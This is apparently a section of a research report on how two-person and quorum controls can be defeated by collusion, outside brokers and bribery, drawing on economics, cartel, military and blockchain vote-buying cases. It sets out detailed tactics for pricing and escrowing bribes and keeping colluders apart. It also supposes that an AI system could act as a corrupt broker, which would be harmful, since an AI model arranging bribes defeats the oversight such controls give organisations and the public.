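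Tirole assumes that the colluders can make a binding deal and that each knows what it is worth to the other. *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) studies partners who have to bargain without knowing each other's private information. This can block a deal even when both would gain. Suppose one controller would gain $100,000 from an act, and the lowest payment the other would accept is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $100,000. The first controller can make only one offer. A higher offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves less profit, and an offer of $50,000 gives the highest expected profit. The other controller refuses it half the time, although a higher offer could have benefited both.

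An employer can also exploit private information. When two people know related things, the employer can question them separately and compare their answers. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) shows that this lets the employer reach the most efficient outcome if the two don't collude, but not if they can. Comparing the accounts of two controllers who saw the same invoice is a useful check only if they haven't agreed on a story.

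*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) examines whether an employer can deliberately make partners less sure of each other's price. In the model, one person may commit a crime, and a monitor can report it or take a bribe to destroy the evidence. In a bank, these could be the maker and the checker. Suppose the maker would gain $50,000 from a fraud but faces a $200,000 penalty if the checker reports it. Suppose also that a checker who covers it up has a 50% chance of being caught and dismissed.

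The smallest bribe the checker will accept then depends on what the job is worth. If it pays $40,000 more than the checker could earn elsewhere, a cover-up costs the checker $20,000 on average, so a slightly larger bribe is enough. If the bank pays every checker the same premium, it has to offer $100,000 to make fraud unprofitable, because only then does the bribe use up the maker's whole gain.

Suppose the bank instead pays the $100,000 premium to one checker in four, chosen at random, and nothing extra to the others. The maker doesn't know who receives it. Any checker would accept a $50,000 bribe, but that would leave the maker no profit. Three in four would accept a token bribe, but the one-in-four chance of a $200,000 penalty cancels the maker's gain. The bank gets the same deterrence for an average premium of $25,000. With the best possible spread of premiums, the average falls to about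 $13,700.

Checkers can't easily undo this by telling the maker what they earn. Those without the premium have a reason to claim they receive it, since that would get them a larger bribe.

The savings are this large because the checkers in the example have no scruples about taking bribes. If checkers differ in how much taking a bribe would trouble them, the maker is already unsure who will accept, and random premiums can make bribery more likely to succeed. Suppose a certain bribe would win over 10% of checkers when they all receive the same premium. If the bank lowers the premium for half of them and raises it for the other half, 40% of the first group might accept and none of the second, which would raise the overall acceptance rate to 20%. Ortner and Chassang prove that some randomness still helps if the best bribe under equal pay is no more than half the penalty for the crime.

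Unequal pay may also seem unfair, and Ortner and Chassang acknowledge that resentful monitors might become easier to bribe. They suggest varying the level of scrutiny instead. A bank could secretly recheck some checkers' approvals more often than others' without making honest checkers worse off. Undercover work has a similar effect. In New York City's Operation Ampscam, police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them.

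All of this makes it harder to agree on a price. Ortner and Chassang assume that a deal holds once made, because the monitor destroys the evidence in front of the person paying for it. Two controllers who must trust each other for years afterwards also have to worry about whether the deal will hold. An intermediary they both trust could help them agree on a price and keep to the deal.

### Paying people to report each other

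Rewards for reporting can undermine a deal even after the partners have agreed on a price. Abbink and Wu (2017), in *Reward self-reporting to deter corruption*, tested these rewards in a bribery experiment where either both the client and the official could report the bribe or only one could. Letting both report was highly effective at deterring bribes. An earlier version of the study, Wu and Abbink (2013), in *Reward Self-Reporting to Deter Corruption*, found that rewards were a strong deterrent when the client and official did not expect to meet again, but a weak one when they did.

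The game above predicts this, since partners who will deal with each other again have more to lose by betraying each other. It is also a warning for employers, because their controllers usually do meet again. As in the other bribery experiments, the stakes were far lower than in a real fraud.

Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence comes from price-fixing, where companies also depend on illegal agreements that no court will enforce. In 1993 the US Department of Justice began guaranteeing that the first company to confess would escape criminal prosecution, provided no investigation had started. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) found that the number of cartels discovered rose soon afterwards and then fell below its earlier level. That would happen if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. However, nobody can count the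 cartels that stayed hidden, and companies may respond differently from two employees who share an office.

A related proposal is to punish only one side of a bribe. *Legalizing Bribe Giving* examines making it legal to pay a bribe while raising the fine for taking one, including a version in which the payer gets immunity only by reporting the bribe. Its model concerns officials who demand bribes for services people are already entitled to. Someone who has to pay a bribe for their own permit has a good reason to complain, unlike two controllers who both profit from colluding, so immunity alone may do less to divide the controllers.

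Rewards can also attract false reports. Suppose the bank from the game would recognize one in five false accusations and dismiss the accuser, at a cost of $300,000. Inventing an accusation then pays if

80% × reward > 20% × $300,000,

which is true of any reward above $75,000. The $80,000 reward would be too high. A reward between $50,000 and $75,000 would make it profitable to betray a real accomplice but not to invent one. In practice the bank wouldn't know where this range lies, or whether it exists at all. Even without rewards, a dishonest controller can extort money from an honest one by threatening a false report.

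Retaliation is a particular problem in a pair. Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out that a wrongdoer can threaten anyone likely to inform. If the employer investigates only after a report, and only one colleague knew about the fraud, the wrongdoer will know who reported it. The employer can protect the informant by responding less predictably, sometimes investigating people nobody has reported and sometimes not acting visibly on a report. However, some real reports will then go without a prompt response.

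It is also hard to tell whether such a policy is working. More reports may mean people are speaking up, or that there is more crime. Ortner and Chassang show that a bank can learn something by comparing checkers under different levels of scrutiny. If the closely watched checkers report more fraud while facing the same makers and the same bribes, extending that scrutiny to a few more checkers should reduce fraud.

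### Partners with reasons to trust

Some people who commit fraud together have already overcome distrust. For *The Ties that Bind* (2015), Free and Murphy interviewed 37 people convicted of group frauds, including insider trading, money laundering and false accounting. Murphy explains in QSB Insight's *Partners in White Collar Crime* that the researchers had set out to study why individuals commit fraud, but almost 60% of the 63 people they interviewed in three US federal prisons described involving others.

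For 21 of the 37, the partnership was a practical arrangement for personal gain. One person usually suggested the fraud, and the partners supplied something the others lacked, such as inside information or the ability to make false credit cards. Free and Murphy call these "individual-serving functional bonds". Because these bonds were common, it seems that partners in fraud don't need to be close friends if each is useful to the other.

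In other cases, colleagues broke the law to help their organization. The recruiter was often a charismatic chief executive who appealed to their pride. The group might begin by interpreting an accounting rule aggressively and move by stages to outright fraud, while potential witnesses ignored it. Because each request goes only slightly further than the last, nobody has to risk being the first to propose fraud, and everyone involved has something to hide by the time the fraud is obvious.

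The remaining bonds were personal, between spouses, relatives or close friends. Such ties have also held some espionage rings together. People this close may already know how the other would react to a proposal to collude. Reporting the other would also end the marriage or friendship, and a reward may not make up for that loss. Murphy says some people got drawn in out of loyalty.

Everyone in the study had found a partner and later been convicted. The study excluded people who never proposed a fraud because they didn't trust a colleague, so the interviews can't show how many frauds distrust prevents. The interviews do suggest that employers should pay attention to how long two controllers have worked together and what else connects them. Murphy recommends job rotation and compulsory holidays. In the game, rotation reduces the value of silence by making another round less likely, but it would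 do little to stop a married couple from colluding.

### The missile crews at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. They worked underground in crews of two, and the military screened and monitored them for reliability. They also had a duty to report misconduct, but none reported the cheating. Investigators found the answers on officers' phones during a drug inquiry.

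According to the US Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), the affair eventually implicated 100 officers. The main inquiry, led by Lieutenant General James Holmes, examined 88 cases and found enough evidence in 79. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 32 of the 79 had sent answers, and most of those had also received some. Of the rest, 39 had only received answers, three had asked for them without getting any, and five had known about the cheating and said nothing.

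The base had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014). If the Air Force had paired them at random, about one crew in six would have had both members from the group of 79. In such a crew, neither officer could report the other's part in the cheating without risking their own career.

The exchanges went on from November 2011 to November 2013. PBS's *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (2014) reports that investigators called the four officers at the centre "the librarians". Air Force commanders said that none of the officers needed help to reach the passing score of 90%. The officers cheated to get perfect scores, which in some cases decided who got promoted.

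Asking a fellow missile officer for a test answer was much less risky than proposing a bank fraud. According to the Observer-Reporter, the inquiry found that instructors at the missile training school had led students to expect help on tests once they reached their bases. An officer who asked a colleague for answers was therefore following a known custom. Crew members took three tests a month during tours of about four years, so anyone who helped a colleague could expect help in return.

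Many also thought their superiors tolerated it. The Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps* reports that 60% of those asked said their squadron leaders knew. The wing commander denied this and complained that not one airman had come forward. Both sides had a reason to shift the blame, but the officers' belief alone would have made reporting seem pointless. Fujii-Takamoto (2016), in *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force*, adds that squadrons had few officers between the young crews and their commanders, which left crew members more loyal to each other than to their leaders.

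There is no sign that any of these officers would have helped with an unauthorized launch, and General Stephen Wilson, who headed the nuclear command, said the cheating on tests never endangered the weapons. But the screening of nuclear personnel relies partly on colleagues reporting lesser misconduct, such as drug use, before it leads to something worse. At Malmstrom that reporting failed for two years. Wilson said there was no evidence of cheating at the other two missile bases, where investigators had questioned crew members but not searched their phones.

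Most of those involved faced fairly mild consequences. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015), a year later 16 officers had lost pay and received reprimands, and most of the others had received lesser administrative penalties. The wing commander resigned, and the Air Force removed nine leaders from their posts. It also stopped recording scores and made the tests pass or fail, so officers who could already pass had little left to gain by cheating.

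## What does an outside broker change?

Two controllers who would both take a bribe may never learn this about each other, because neither dares to bring it up. An outside broker can get around this problem by arranging a corrupt deal among people who do not, or need not, deal with each other. The broker could be a fixer, a firm or, in principle, an AI system.

In the earlier example, the two controllers have reservation prices of $200,000 and $500,000, and a buyer wants them to release a false payment of $50 million. A broker helps first by knowing the prices. Someone who has done business with both controllers, or knows about their debts, can tell the buyer that $700,000 plus a commission will be enough, and how to divide it.

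The broker can guarantee payment by holding the buyer's money and handing it to the controllers once the false payment has gone through. Without that guarantee, the buyer and the controllers each want the other to go first. In the Munich experiment, bribers had to pay first, and some deals failed because officials took the money and did nothing.

Each controller also deals only with the broker, so neither has to propose a crime to a colleague, and neither can testify to what the other agreed to. The broker provides some moral distance too, because the buyer never offers anyone a bribe in person and each controller can think of the approval as a favour to an acquaintance.

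The controllers in such a deal have no agreement with each other, so this is correlated compromise without collusion. Controls that look for contact between the controllers will miss it, even if the employer reads every message they exchange. Offering each a reward for reporting the other won't help if neither knows what the other has done, although either could still report the broker. Unless the broker has given them a story, questioning them separately might work better than usual, because they haven't agreed on one.

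With only two controllers, it is hard for a broker to keep them from knowing about each other's involvement. A maker bribed to enter a false payment will expect the checker to catch it, so the broker has to promise that the checker won't be a problem. If there is only one checker, the maker then knows who else is involved. Under a 5-of-9 rule, a controller who hears the same promise learns only that at least four of the other eight have agreed.

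### Knowing the prices

In Fan and colleagues' bribery experiment, the briber moved first, and the broker knew the lowest bribe the official would accept. Without a broker, requiring two officials significantly reduced corruption because it made the briber less certain of success. The informed broker completely cancelled this benefit.

The earlier bargaining example, in which a single offer of $50,000 for an act worth $100,000 succeeded half the time, shows how this can happen. Suppose the buyer now needs two controllers, each with a price equally likely to be anywhere up to $100,000, and pays only if both accept. A buyer who offers each of them a fraction x of the $100,000 earns on average

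$100,000 × (1 − 2x) × x².

This is highest when x is one third. Each controller then accepts one time in three, and both accept one time in nine. A broker who knows the prices can arrange the deal whenever they add up to less than $100,000, which happens half the time. The chances of success are:

| | One controller | Two controllers |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer has to guess the prices | 50% | 11% |
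| A broker knows the prices | 100% | 50% |

In the example, two controllers are as easy to bribe with a broker as one controller is without one. The exact match depends on the numbers chosen, but the broker makes bribery easier by removing uncertainty, as in the experiment. Even if buyers can hire a broker, adding a second controller still halves their chance of success.

The broker's fee also protects the organization a little. If the broker charges $20,000, the two prices must add up to less than $80,000. The chance of a deal then falls from 50% to 32%, which is still almost three times the chance without a broker.

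In Schikora's experiment, pairs of officials made more corrupt deals than lone officials even without a broker, perhaps because the bribers learned over ten rounds with the same people what a pair would accept. A broker is probably most useful to a buyer who gets only one attempt. But the broker has to find out the controllers' prices, and controllers have a reason to exaggerate them to anyone who asks.

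### A go-between with nothing to do

A broker might make bribery more common even without supplying information or guaranteeing payment. Drugov, Hamman and Serra tested this in *Intermediaries in Corruption* (2011) with a four-player game involving a citizen, an official, an intermediary and a bystander. Each player gets 35 units, worth 25 cents each. The citizen can pay the intermediary between 2 and 21 units. The intermediary keeps one as a commission and must offer the rest to the official.

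If the official accepts, the citizen receives 16 units, the official loses 5 and the bystander loses 15. A bribe of 10 therefore leaves the citizen and the official with 40 units each and the bystander with 20. If the official refuses, the citizen gets everything back except the commission. The players meet once and never learn who the others are.

The intermediary makes no decisions in this game. Drugov, Hamman and Serra compared it with a version in which the citizen dealt directly with the official. In both versions the citizen knew the official's lowest acceptable bribe, and an official who took the bribe was certain to deliver. The intermediary therefore added no information or guarantee, but corruption was still higher with the intermediary. The researchers conclude that intermediaries lower the moral cost of bribery for both sides. They suggest that an intermediary may take on some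 of the responsibility for starting the deal, or may make bribery look like a normal procedure.

The evidence for this explanation is stronger for citizens who pay bribes than for officials who take them. In a questionnaire after the game, citizens who had paid a bribe were more likely to call their own conduct fair if they had used the intermediary, but officials who had taken a bribe were not. Even the bystanders judged the citizens less harshly when there was an intermediary. The bystander's loss was only $3.75, though, and people guarding a vault or a pathogen may find it harder to ignore the harm.

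### Whom to punish

Many intermediaries do honest work, such as helping businesses with permits, which gives corrupt ones cover. Hu and Oak (2023), in *Intermediated corruption under asymmetric punishment*, examine whether punishing only the bribe-taker can reduce bribery when people can pay either directly or through an intermediary. In their model, the complexity of the official procedure can also change, which matters because a complicated procedure gives people a reason to hire help.

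Immunity for the buyer achieves less when there is a broker, because the buyer may not know which controllers got the money, or whether any did. The broker knows, so immunity for the broker could help investigators more.

Offering immunity to everyone could be a mistake. In *Asymmetric Sanctions and Corruption*, Perrotta Berlin, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2026) studied a 1997 Chinese reform that made the law treat the two sides of some bribes more differently. They show that leniency towards both those who pay and those who take bribes can weaken the incentive to report. Each side is more willing to report when it fears that the other will do so first, and it has less reason to fear this if everyone can expect mild treatment.

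### The consultancy that ran cartels

AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, sold some of a broker's services to companies that were fixing prices. Like colluding controllers, its clients had reasons to distrust each other. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10 December 2003* (2003), the main producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics and rubber, divided up the European market from 1971 to 1999. In the cartel's last year, they accounted for more than 90% of a market worth €250 million. Each had agreed to a market share but could profit by secretly selling more.

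AC-Treuhand joined in 1993. *Liability for Aiding and Abetting in EU Competition Cases* (Caruso and Sakkers, 2008) quotes the Commission's list of what the firm did. It collected the companies' sales figures, organized an audit of them and calculated how far each company had strayed from its agreed share. The members used these calculations to work out compensation. When members quarrelled, the firm encouraged them to compromise. It printed the agreed shares on pink and red papers that nobody could take off the premises, and kept the original 1971 agreement in its safe. It also paid for participants' travel so that the trips wouldn't show up in their employers' accounts, and advised them on how to avoid detection.

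The audited figures served much the same purpose as a broker's knowledge of prices, because companies that didn't believe each other could rely on a third party's numbers. AC-Treuhand also did part of the work of guaranteeing payment by calculating the deviations, although the Commission's list doesn't include holding or paying out the compensation.

AC-Treuhand's clients met in person, often in Zurich, so the secrecy protected them only from outsiders. Dealing with a professional firm may have made the cartel feel more like ordinary business, but the participants can hardly have thought it was legal, since the firm had briefed them on the legal dangers.

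The Commission fined the producers €69.5 million in total and AC-Treuhand a symbolic €1,000, because fining an organizer was fairly new. AC-Treuhand argued in court that it had not been a party to the cartel, and lost in 2008. A year later the Commission fined it again for its part in two cartels in heat stabilizers, which are additives for plastics. The new fines totaled €348,000, according to Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2009). The EU Court of Justice upheld that decision in 2015 and confirmed that the consultancy's service contract with the producers was itself an illegal agreement, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2015).

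AC-Treuhand could not stop its clients from reporting their cartels. Akzo, the largest peroxide producer, was the first to report that industry's cartel and paid no fine. Chemtura also escaped a fine because it had revealed the heat stabilizer cartels (European Commission, 2009). AC-Treuhand could not always get its clients to agree either. It helped rework the peroxide arrangement in 1998, but the members failed to settle on new quotas and the cartel ended in 1999.

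### Everyone the broker knows

A broker who keeps the controllers apart still knows all of them. Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006) model the risk this creates in *How to Organize Crime*. Members of a criminal group can give each other compromising information about themselves, such as their identity or evidence of a crime. Whoever holds the information can punish the person it concerns, which helps keep that person cooperative. But if the authorities catch the holder, they also catch everyone whose information the holder has.

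When all members are about equally likely to be caught, the model's best arrangement is either to share nothing or to form separate pairs. When the risks differ enough, a hub is better, in which the riskier members give their information to one or two people whom the authorities are unlikely to catch. In an example with four people, two face a 25% risk. The other two do best as a separate pair unless their risk exceeds about 44%, when they do better to attach themselves to the safer two.

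An outside broker is well placed to be a hub, because employers watch their controllers much more closely than they watch strangers. Baccara and Bar-Isaac also consider authorities who can catch only people who actively take part in crime, which makes a hub who never takes part completely safe. In their example, each active member adds 1 unit of value, each arrest subtracts 2, and active members have a 25% chance of arrest. On those numbers, a hub with three active members is worth 1.5 units and two pairs are worth 0.5. Baccara and Bar-Isaac value the hub arrangement at 3, but they leave out the three members' own risk of arrest, which they do count for the pairs.

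The same approach shows when a broker makes controllers safer. Suppose investigators have a 5% chance of catching each person directly, including the broker, and that anyone they catch reveals everybody they can identify. The chance that investigators find a given controller is then:

| Who can identify whom | Two controllers | Five controllers |
|---|---|---|
| The controllers know each other and use no broker | 9.8% | 22.6% |
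| The broker knows the controllers, but they can't identify the broker | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| The broker and the controllers can identify each other | 14.3% | 26.5% |

For two controllers, an anonymous broker is no safer than a colleague, since each controller still has one other person who could expose them. For five controllers, the broker cuts the risk by more than half. A broker who works from abroad and faces a 1% chance of being caught would lower it to about 6%. The benefit disappears if the controllers can identify the broker, because investigators who catch any one controller can reach all the others through the broker.

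### Doubts about the broker

Controllers would therefore be safest with a broker they can't identify, but they would have little reason to trust that broker, who could be an undercover investigator, like the New York police officers who posed as electrical inspectors. A controller who knows the broker well has less reason to fear an undercover investigation, but can also lead investigators to the broker.

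The broker can also prove what each controller did, and may later use that proof to demand money or another illegal approval. In the hub that Baccara and Bar-Isaac describe, members give the person at the centre evidence against themselves and get none in return, so they cannot punish that person.

No broker can bribe a controller who would refuse any sum, but a broker who knows the staff can avoid approaching that person if others can make up the quorum. If the rule requires that person's approval, the deal fails, and the person may report the approach.

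Even controllers who are willing to take the money have to believe that they will get it. Suppose the broker is holding the $700,000 for the pair and earns a commission of $70,000 on each completed deal. The broker could keep the $700,000, since neither controller can go to the police without confessing. If another deal of the same size follows each honest one with probability d, dealing honestly is worth

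$70,000 / (1 − d),

which is more than $700,000 only if d is above 90%. A broker with a steady stream of clients might meet that condition, but one who is arranging a single theft would do better to disappear with the money. The controllers could ask for payment in advance, but then the buyer has to trust them. On a blockchain, a program can hold the money and release it automatically, so that nobody has to rely on the broker's honesty for payment.

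## What do bribery attacks on blockchains show about buying a quorum?

Programs that make such automatic payments are called smart contracts. They run on a blockchain, a public record of transactions maintained by thousands of computers. On Bitcoin, miners compete through heavy computation to add the next block of transactions, and the network accepts the version of the record that took the most computation. On Ethereum, validators each deposit 32 ether (ETH), the network's currency, and vote on which blocks to accept. Many projects on these networks are decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members vote on how to spend a shared treasury, usually with one vote per token.

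In all of these systems, a large enough group can do things that no member could do alone, such as reversing a payment or emptying the treasury. Researchers have studied the bribery of such groups in unusual detail, because blockchains remove several obstacles to bribery. The rules are public, so a buyer knows how many votes are enough. Anyone can check how a validator voted. A smart contract can pay the bribe as soon as it receives proof of that vote, so neither side has to trust the other.

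### Renting a majority

*Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) traces research on bribery attacks to Joseph Bonneau, who argued in 2016 that an attacker could rent power over a blockchain instead of buying it. An attacker who pays existing miners to switch sides for an hour has no large investment in the currency to protect, whereas Bitcoin's defenders had assumed that anyone with most of the mining power would have too much invested in it to attack it.

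Renting can also be cheap, because the attacker only has to pay miners slightly more than they would otherwise earn. Suppose each block earns 25 bitcoins, as it did in 2015, and the attacker pays a 3% premium to replace six blocks. If the attack succeeds, the attacker collects the rewards for the new blocks, so the net cost is 6 × 3% × 25 = 4.5 bitcoins. The miners of the six original blocks would lose 150 bitcoins between them, so they have good reason to outbid the attacker if they notice in time.

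An attacker on a two-person control can get their own people hired as controllers, which is like buying power and may take years, or bribe the existing controllers for one afternoon, which is like renting it.

### A bribe that nobody collects

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe that can succeed without the attacker paying anything. Andrew Miller came up with the attack, which targets systems that establish facts about the outside world by asking people to vote and rewarding those who vote with the majority. Voters who expect the others to tell the truth earn the reward by telling the truth too.

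Suppose 101 people vote on whether a shipment arrived, and each person who votes with the majority earns $100. The shipment did not arrive. An attacker promises $101 to everyone who votes "arrived", payable only if "arrived" loses. One voter's earnings are then:

| | Most others vote "not arrived" | Most others vote "arrived" |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "not arrived" | $100 | $0 |
| Vote "arrived", without the promise | $0 | $100 |
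| Vote "arrived", with the promise | $101 | $100 |

With the promise, voting "arrived" is better in both cases. If all the voters follow their own interest, "arrived" wins unanimously and the attacker owes nothing. The attack is named after the size of the promise, which is the ordinary reward P plus a small amount, epsilon.

The attacker still needs enough money to make the promise believable. The attacker would owe the most, $5,050, if "arrived" lost by one vote and 50 people collected $101 each. A smart contract can hold that sum where every voter can see it.

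Bitcoin is open to the same attack, because miners earn their reward only if the version they work on wins. When the reward is 25 bitcoins, an attacker can promise 25.01 to anyone who works on the attacker's version, payable if that version loses. Buterin suggests that Bitcoin may have survived because enough miners are unselfish that attackers can't be sure of success.

Military officers can face a similar choice during a coup. An officer may go to prison for opposing a coup that succeeds or for joining one that fails. Plotters who can guarantee their supporters a comfortable exile if the coup fails are making much the same offer as Buterin's attacker.

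### A majority for three dollars

Buterin's attack relies on voters wanting to be on the winning side. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that a buyer can capture a majority for almost nothing even when voters gain nothing by agreeing with each other, provided the buyer can pay more for a vote that changes the result.

Dal Bó's 2004 draft illustrates this with three neighbours who own a green that a developer wants to build on. Suppose each neighbour would lose $100,000 from the sale, and two votes are enough to approve it. The developer promises each neighbour $1 for a yes vote, plus $100,000 if that vote turns out to be decisive. One neighbour's position is then:

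| The other two neighbours | Vote no | Vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote no | $0 | $1 |
| One votes yes, one votes no | $0 | $1 |
| Both vote yes | −$100,000 | −$99,999 |

In the middle row, a yes vote brings about the sale, but the bribe covers the loss. Voting yes is better by a dollar in every row, so all three vote yes. The sale would still go through if any one of them had voted no, so none of their votes is decisive. The developer pays $3 for a sale that costs the neighbours $300,000, whereas a single owner would have demanded $100,000.

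If the neighbours talked it over and promised to vote no, each would still gain a dollar by breaking the promise. To prevent this, they would need a binding agreement that made anyone who voted yes pay the others.

Newman (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about miners in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*. If many small miners share the mining power, each has little effect on whether an attack succeeds and bears little of the damage, so bribing them is cheaper. Spreading power more widely, which people usually consider safer, can therefore make this attack easier.

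### Why two out of two costs more

The discount disappears when everyone has to agree. The earlier pair had reservation prices of $200,000 and $500,000, and we assume for now that they object only to the act itself, not to signing. The first controller would approve for a dollar if the second refuses, because that approval changes nothing, but would want $200,000 if the second approves, because it then completes the act. The buyer needs both to approve, which makes each approval decisive, so the buyer has to pay the full $700,000 however the promises are worded.

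Dal Bó finds the same for committees of any size. A buyer can capture a committee at almost no cost under any majority rule short of unanimity. Unanimity prevents this because approval then requires every member's vote.

One spare controller is enough to bring the discount back. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the buyer can make the neighbours' offer to all three controllers, and none of them will be decisive. It makes little difference if the approvals come one at a time and the act goes ahead after the second, because the buyer can promise the third controller the full price and then tell the other two that refusing won't stop anything. Under a 5-of-9 rule, the buyer needs six controllers instead of five to get the discount.

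An organization that wants a spare controller in case of illness could keep the spare's key inactive until one of the other two is away. The rule would then always be 2-of-2, and a buyer could not make the spare compete with the others for a bribe.

A buyer can sometimes get a majority cheaply with a flat payment for each yes vote, without elaborate promises. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* gives an example with three voters. Each voter's loss from approval is equally likely to be any amount up to $100,000, and the buyer doesn't know the amounts. If the buyer offers each voter $29,700, or $89,100 in total, approval is the only stable outcome. Voters with small losses accept the money, and the others then expect their own votes to matter less, so they accept too. To be certain of winning over a single decision-maker, the buyer would have to offer $100,000.

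The same paper discusses the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who, according to one witness, tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the rest of the jury. A buyer facing a 2-of-2 rule would gain more from the opposite lie, telling each controller that the other will refuse, because a controller who believes this may think that signing is harmless.

### The personal cost of signing

So far, the controllers have cared only about whether the act goes ahead. Real controllers also risk their jobs and freedom by signing, and may feel guilty even if the act never happens. Dal Bó treats this as a separate loss that a voter bears for casting the wrong vote, whatever the result. The buyer can avoid compensating voters for the harm they expect from the result, but must still compensate everyone who votes yes for this separate loss.

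Suppose every controller has a reservation price of $200,000. In one organization, $150,000 of that is the personal cost of signing and $50,000 is for the harm the act would do. In another, the amounts are reversed. The cheapest way to buy an approval then costs:

| Rule | Personal cost $150,000, harm $50,000 | Personal cost $50,000, harm $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | $200,000 | $200,000 |
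| 2-of-2 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 2-of-3 | $400,000 | $150,000 |

In the first organization, the buyer's best option is to pay two controllers in full, so the spare controller makes no difference. In the second, the buyer pays all three controllers $50,000 each, and the $150,000 total is less than the cost of bribing one controller who decides alone.

A bank officer who considers approving a false payment probably worries more about prison than about the bank's losses, so a 2-of-3 rule may be nearly as expensive to defeat with bribes as a 2-of-2 rule. Someone who guards a pathogen or a missile may refuse a bribe mainly because of the harm that would follow. Requiring everyone's agreement matters more in that case, at least if the controllers would accept "it will happen anyway" as an excuse, which many people wouldn't.

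### Bribery contracts for Ethereum

*Smart Contracts and Bribes*, a 2018 post on the security research blog Bentham's Gaze, raised the question of whether contracts for bribing Bitcoin-style miners could also work on networks that rely on deposits. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues answered by writing three bribery contracts for Ethereum, each costing at most $8 in network fees to set up.

In one bribery attack on Ethereum, the attacker pays validators to vote for a version of recent history that leaves out a block somebody else added. The bribe only has to exceed what a validator earns for a single vote, which is very little. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues put the total bribe at less than 0.09 ETH, or about $334, although validators have some $115 billion on deposit. The attacker needs two turns in a row at adding blocks, and the attack fails if too few of the other validators would take a bribe.

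Another contract pays validators to leave the network, which increases the voting share of those who stay. Each departure costs 9.23 ETH, or about $41,000 at September 2025 prices, because the validator gives up years of future income. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues consider this affordable for a motivated attacker, but it covers only one validator. In their example, the largest group of validators wants to raise its share from 23.9% to 33%, enough to threaten the network's operation. Nearly 318,000 other validators would have to leave, which would cost about $13 billion. The group would also need to gain more than $1.1 billion a year elsewhere to make this worthwhile. Even then, validators could take the money and rejoin under a new address.

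The remaining contract auctions off influence over the random numbers that Ethereum uses to decide who adds blocks.

The estimates for the first two contracts differ so much because each bribe has to replace what the validator gives up. Neither estimate depends directly on how much money the network protects.

### Buying votes in secret

A bribe paid through a public contract leaves a record of who took the money. A Dark DAO buys votes while keeping its participants confidential. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) built the first working prototype in *DAO Decentralization*. It relies on trusted hardware, a processor designed to keep a program's data hidden even from the machine's owner. The program pays people only if they vote as instructed.

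Austgen and colleagues also prove, within their model, that the risk of large-scale bribery rises as voting power in a DAO becomes more widely spread. They did not consider Dark DAOs a threat in 2023, because a few large holders still controlled most DAOs and an attacker could deal with them directly instead of bribing a crowd.

A hidden vote market could keep bribed controllers from having contact with each other, as a broker does. But the prototype buys votes that a computer can verify, from people who already hold tokens.

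### What votes have sold for

By 2025, anyone could rent DAO votes openly. DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* describes LobbyFi, a marketplace where token holders lend their votes and buyers pay to direct them, one proposal at a time. When a proposal has a clear beneficiary, LobbyFi generally charges about 1% of the expected gain. Its staff decide which votes to sell and can refuse sales on proposals they consider harmful.

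The best-known sale of votes was in April 2025, in the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *DAO Discussion* (2025), a buyer paid 5 ETH, about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes in an election to an oversight committee. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million, so renting them cost around 0.15% of their value. In an earlier vote, someone paid 0.0652 ETH, roughly $130, for about 20 million votes.

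The candidate, who said he had not asked for the votes, finished in the top five but did not win one of the three available seats. Because the sale was public, other voters could respond by backing his rivals. Several DAO members opposed a ban for this reason, arguing that it would only hide such deals.

However, one participant in the discussion traced 98% of LobbyFi's Arbitrum votes to a single wallet. The buyer rented a large block of votes, probably from one owner, who didn't have to betray anyone. This made it a weak test of bribing a crowd.

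Later that year, blockful, a company that works on DAO security, bought votes for 1.4 ETH in the election for Arbitrum's Security Council. The council's twelve members hold keys to the network, and any nine can make emergency changes. In *Governance Security* (2025), blockful calls the purchase a stress test and says it would have resigned the seat. Large voters reacted, and blockful lost. It later estimated that a guaranteed seat would cost about $8.5 million in tokens. Critics objected that the company had risked the network's reputation to prove a known point.

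This attack is closer to an attack on two-person controls, because the council is a 9-of-12 control. An attacker who can influence which controllers are appointed may not have to bribe the existing ones. Four seats on this council are enough to block an emergency change. Arbitrum has since adopted a safeguard for another body. Under the rules in *2026 AGV Council Elections*, a candidate who would have lost without purchased votes must win a second vote to keep the seat.

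In 2026, several attackers bought voting power outright:

- In July, an attacker bought about $4 million of tokens in BonkDAO and used a vote to drain about $20 million from its treasury, according to Castro (2026), in *Exploit or Just Lax Governance?*.
- In August, an attacker spent $951 on tokens of Term Labs, a lending project, and took about $8.5 million, as Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026) reports.
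- In October, a last-minute vote gave an attacker control of Hifi Finance's DAO before about $1 million in collateral moved, according to a researcher cited in EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026).

Insiders can buy votes too. *Compound Foundation accused of 'misappropriating' DAO funds* (Harrison, 2026) reports that a member accused the foundation behind a lending project of spending $8.42 million of the DAO's own money on voting tokens before two important votes.

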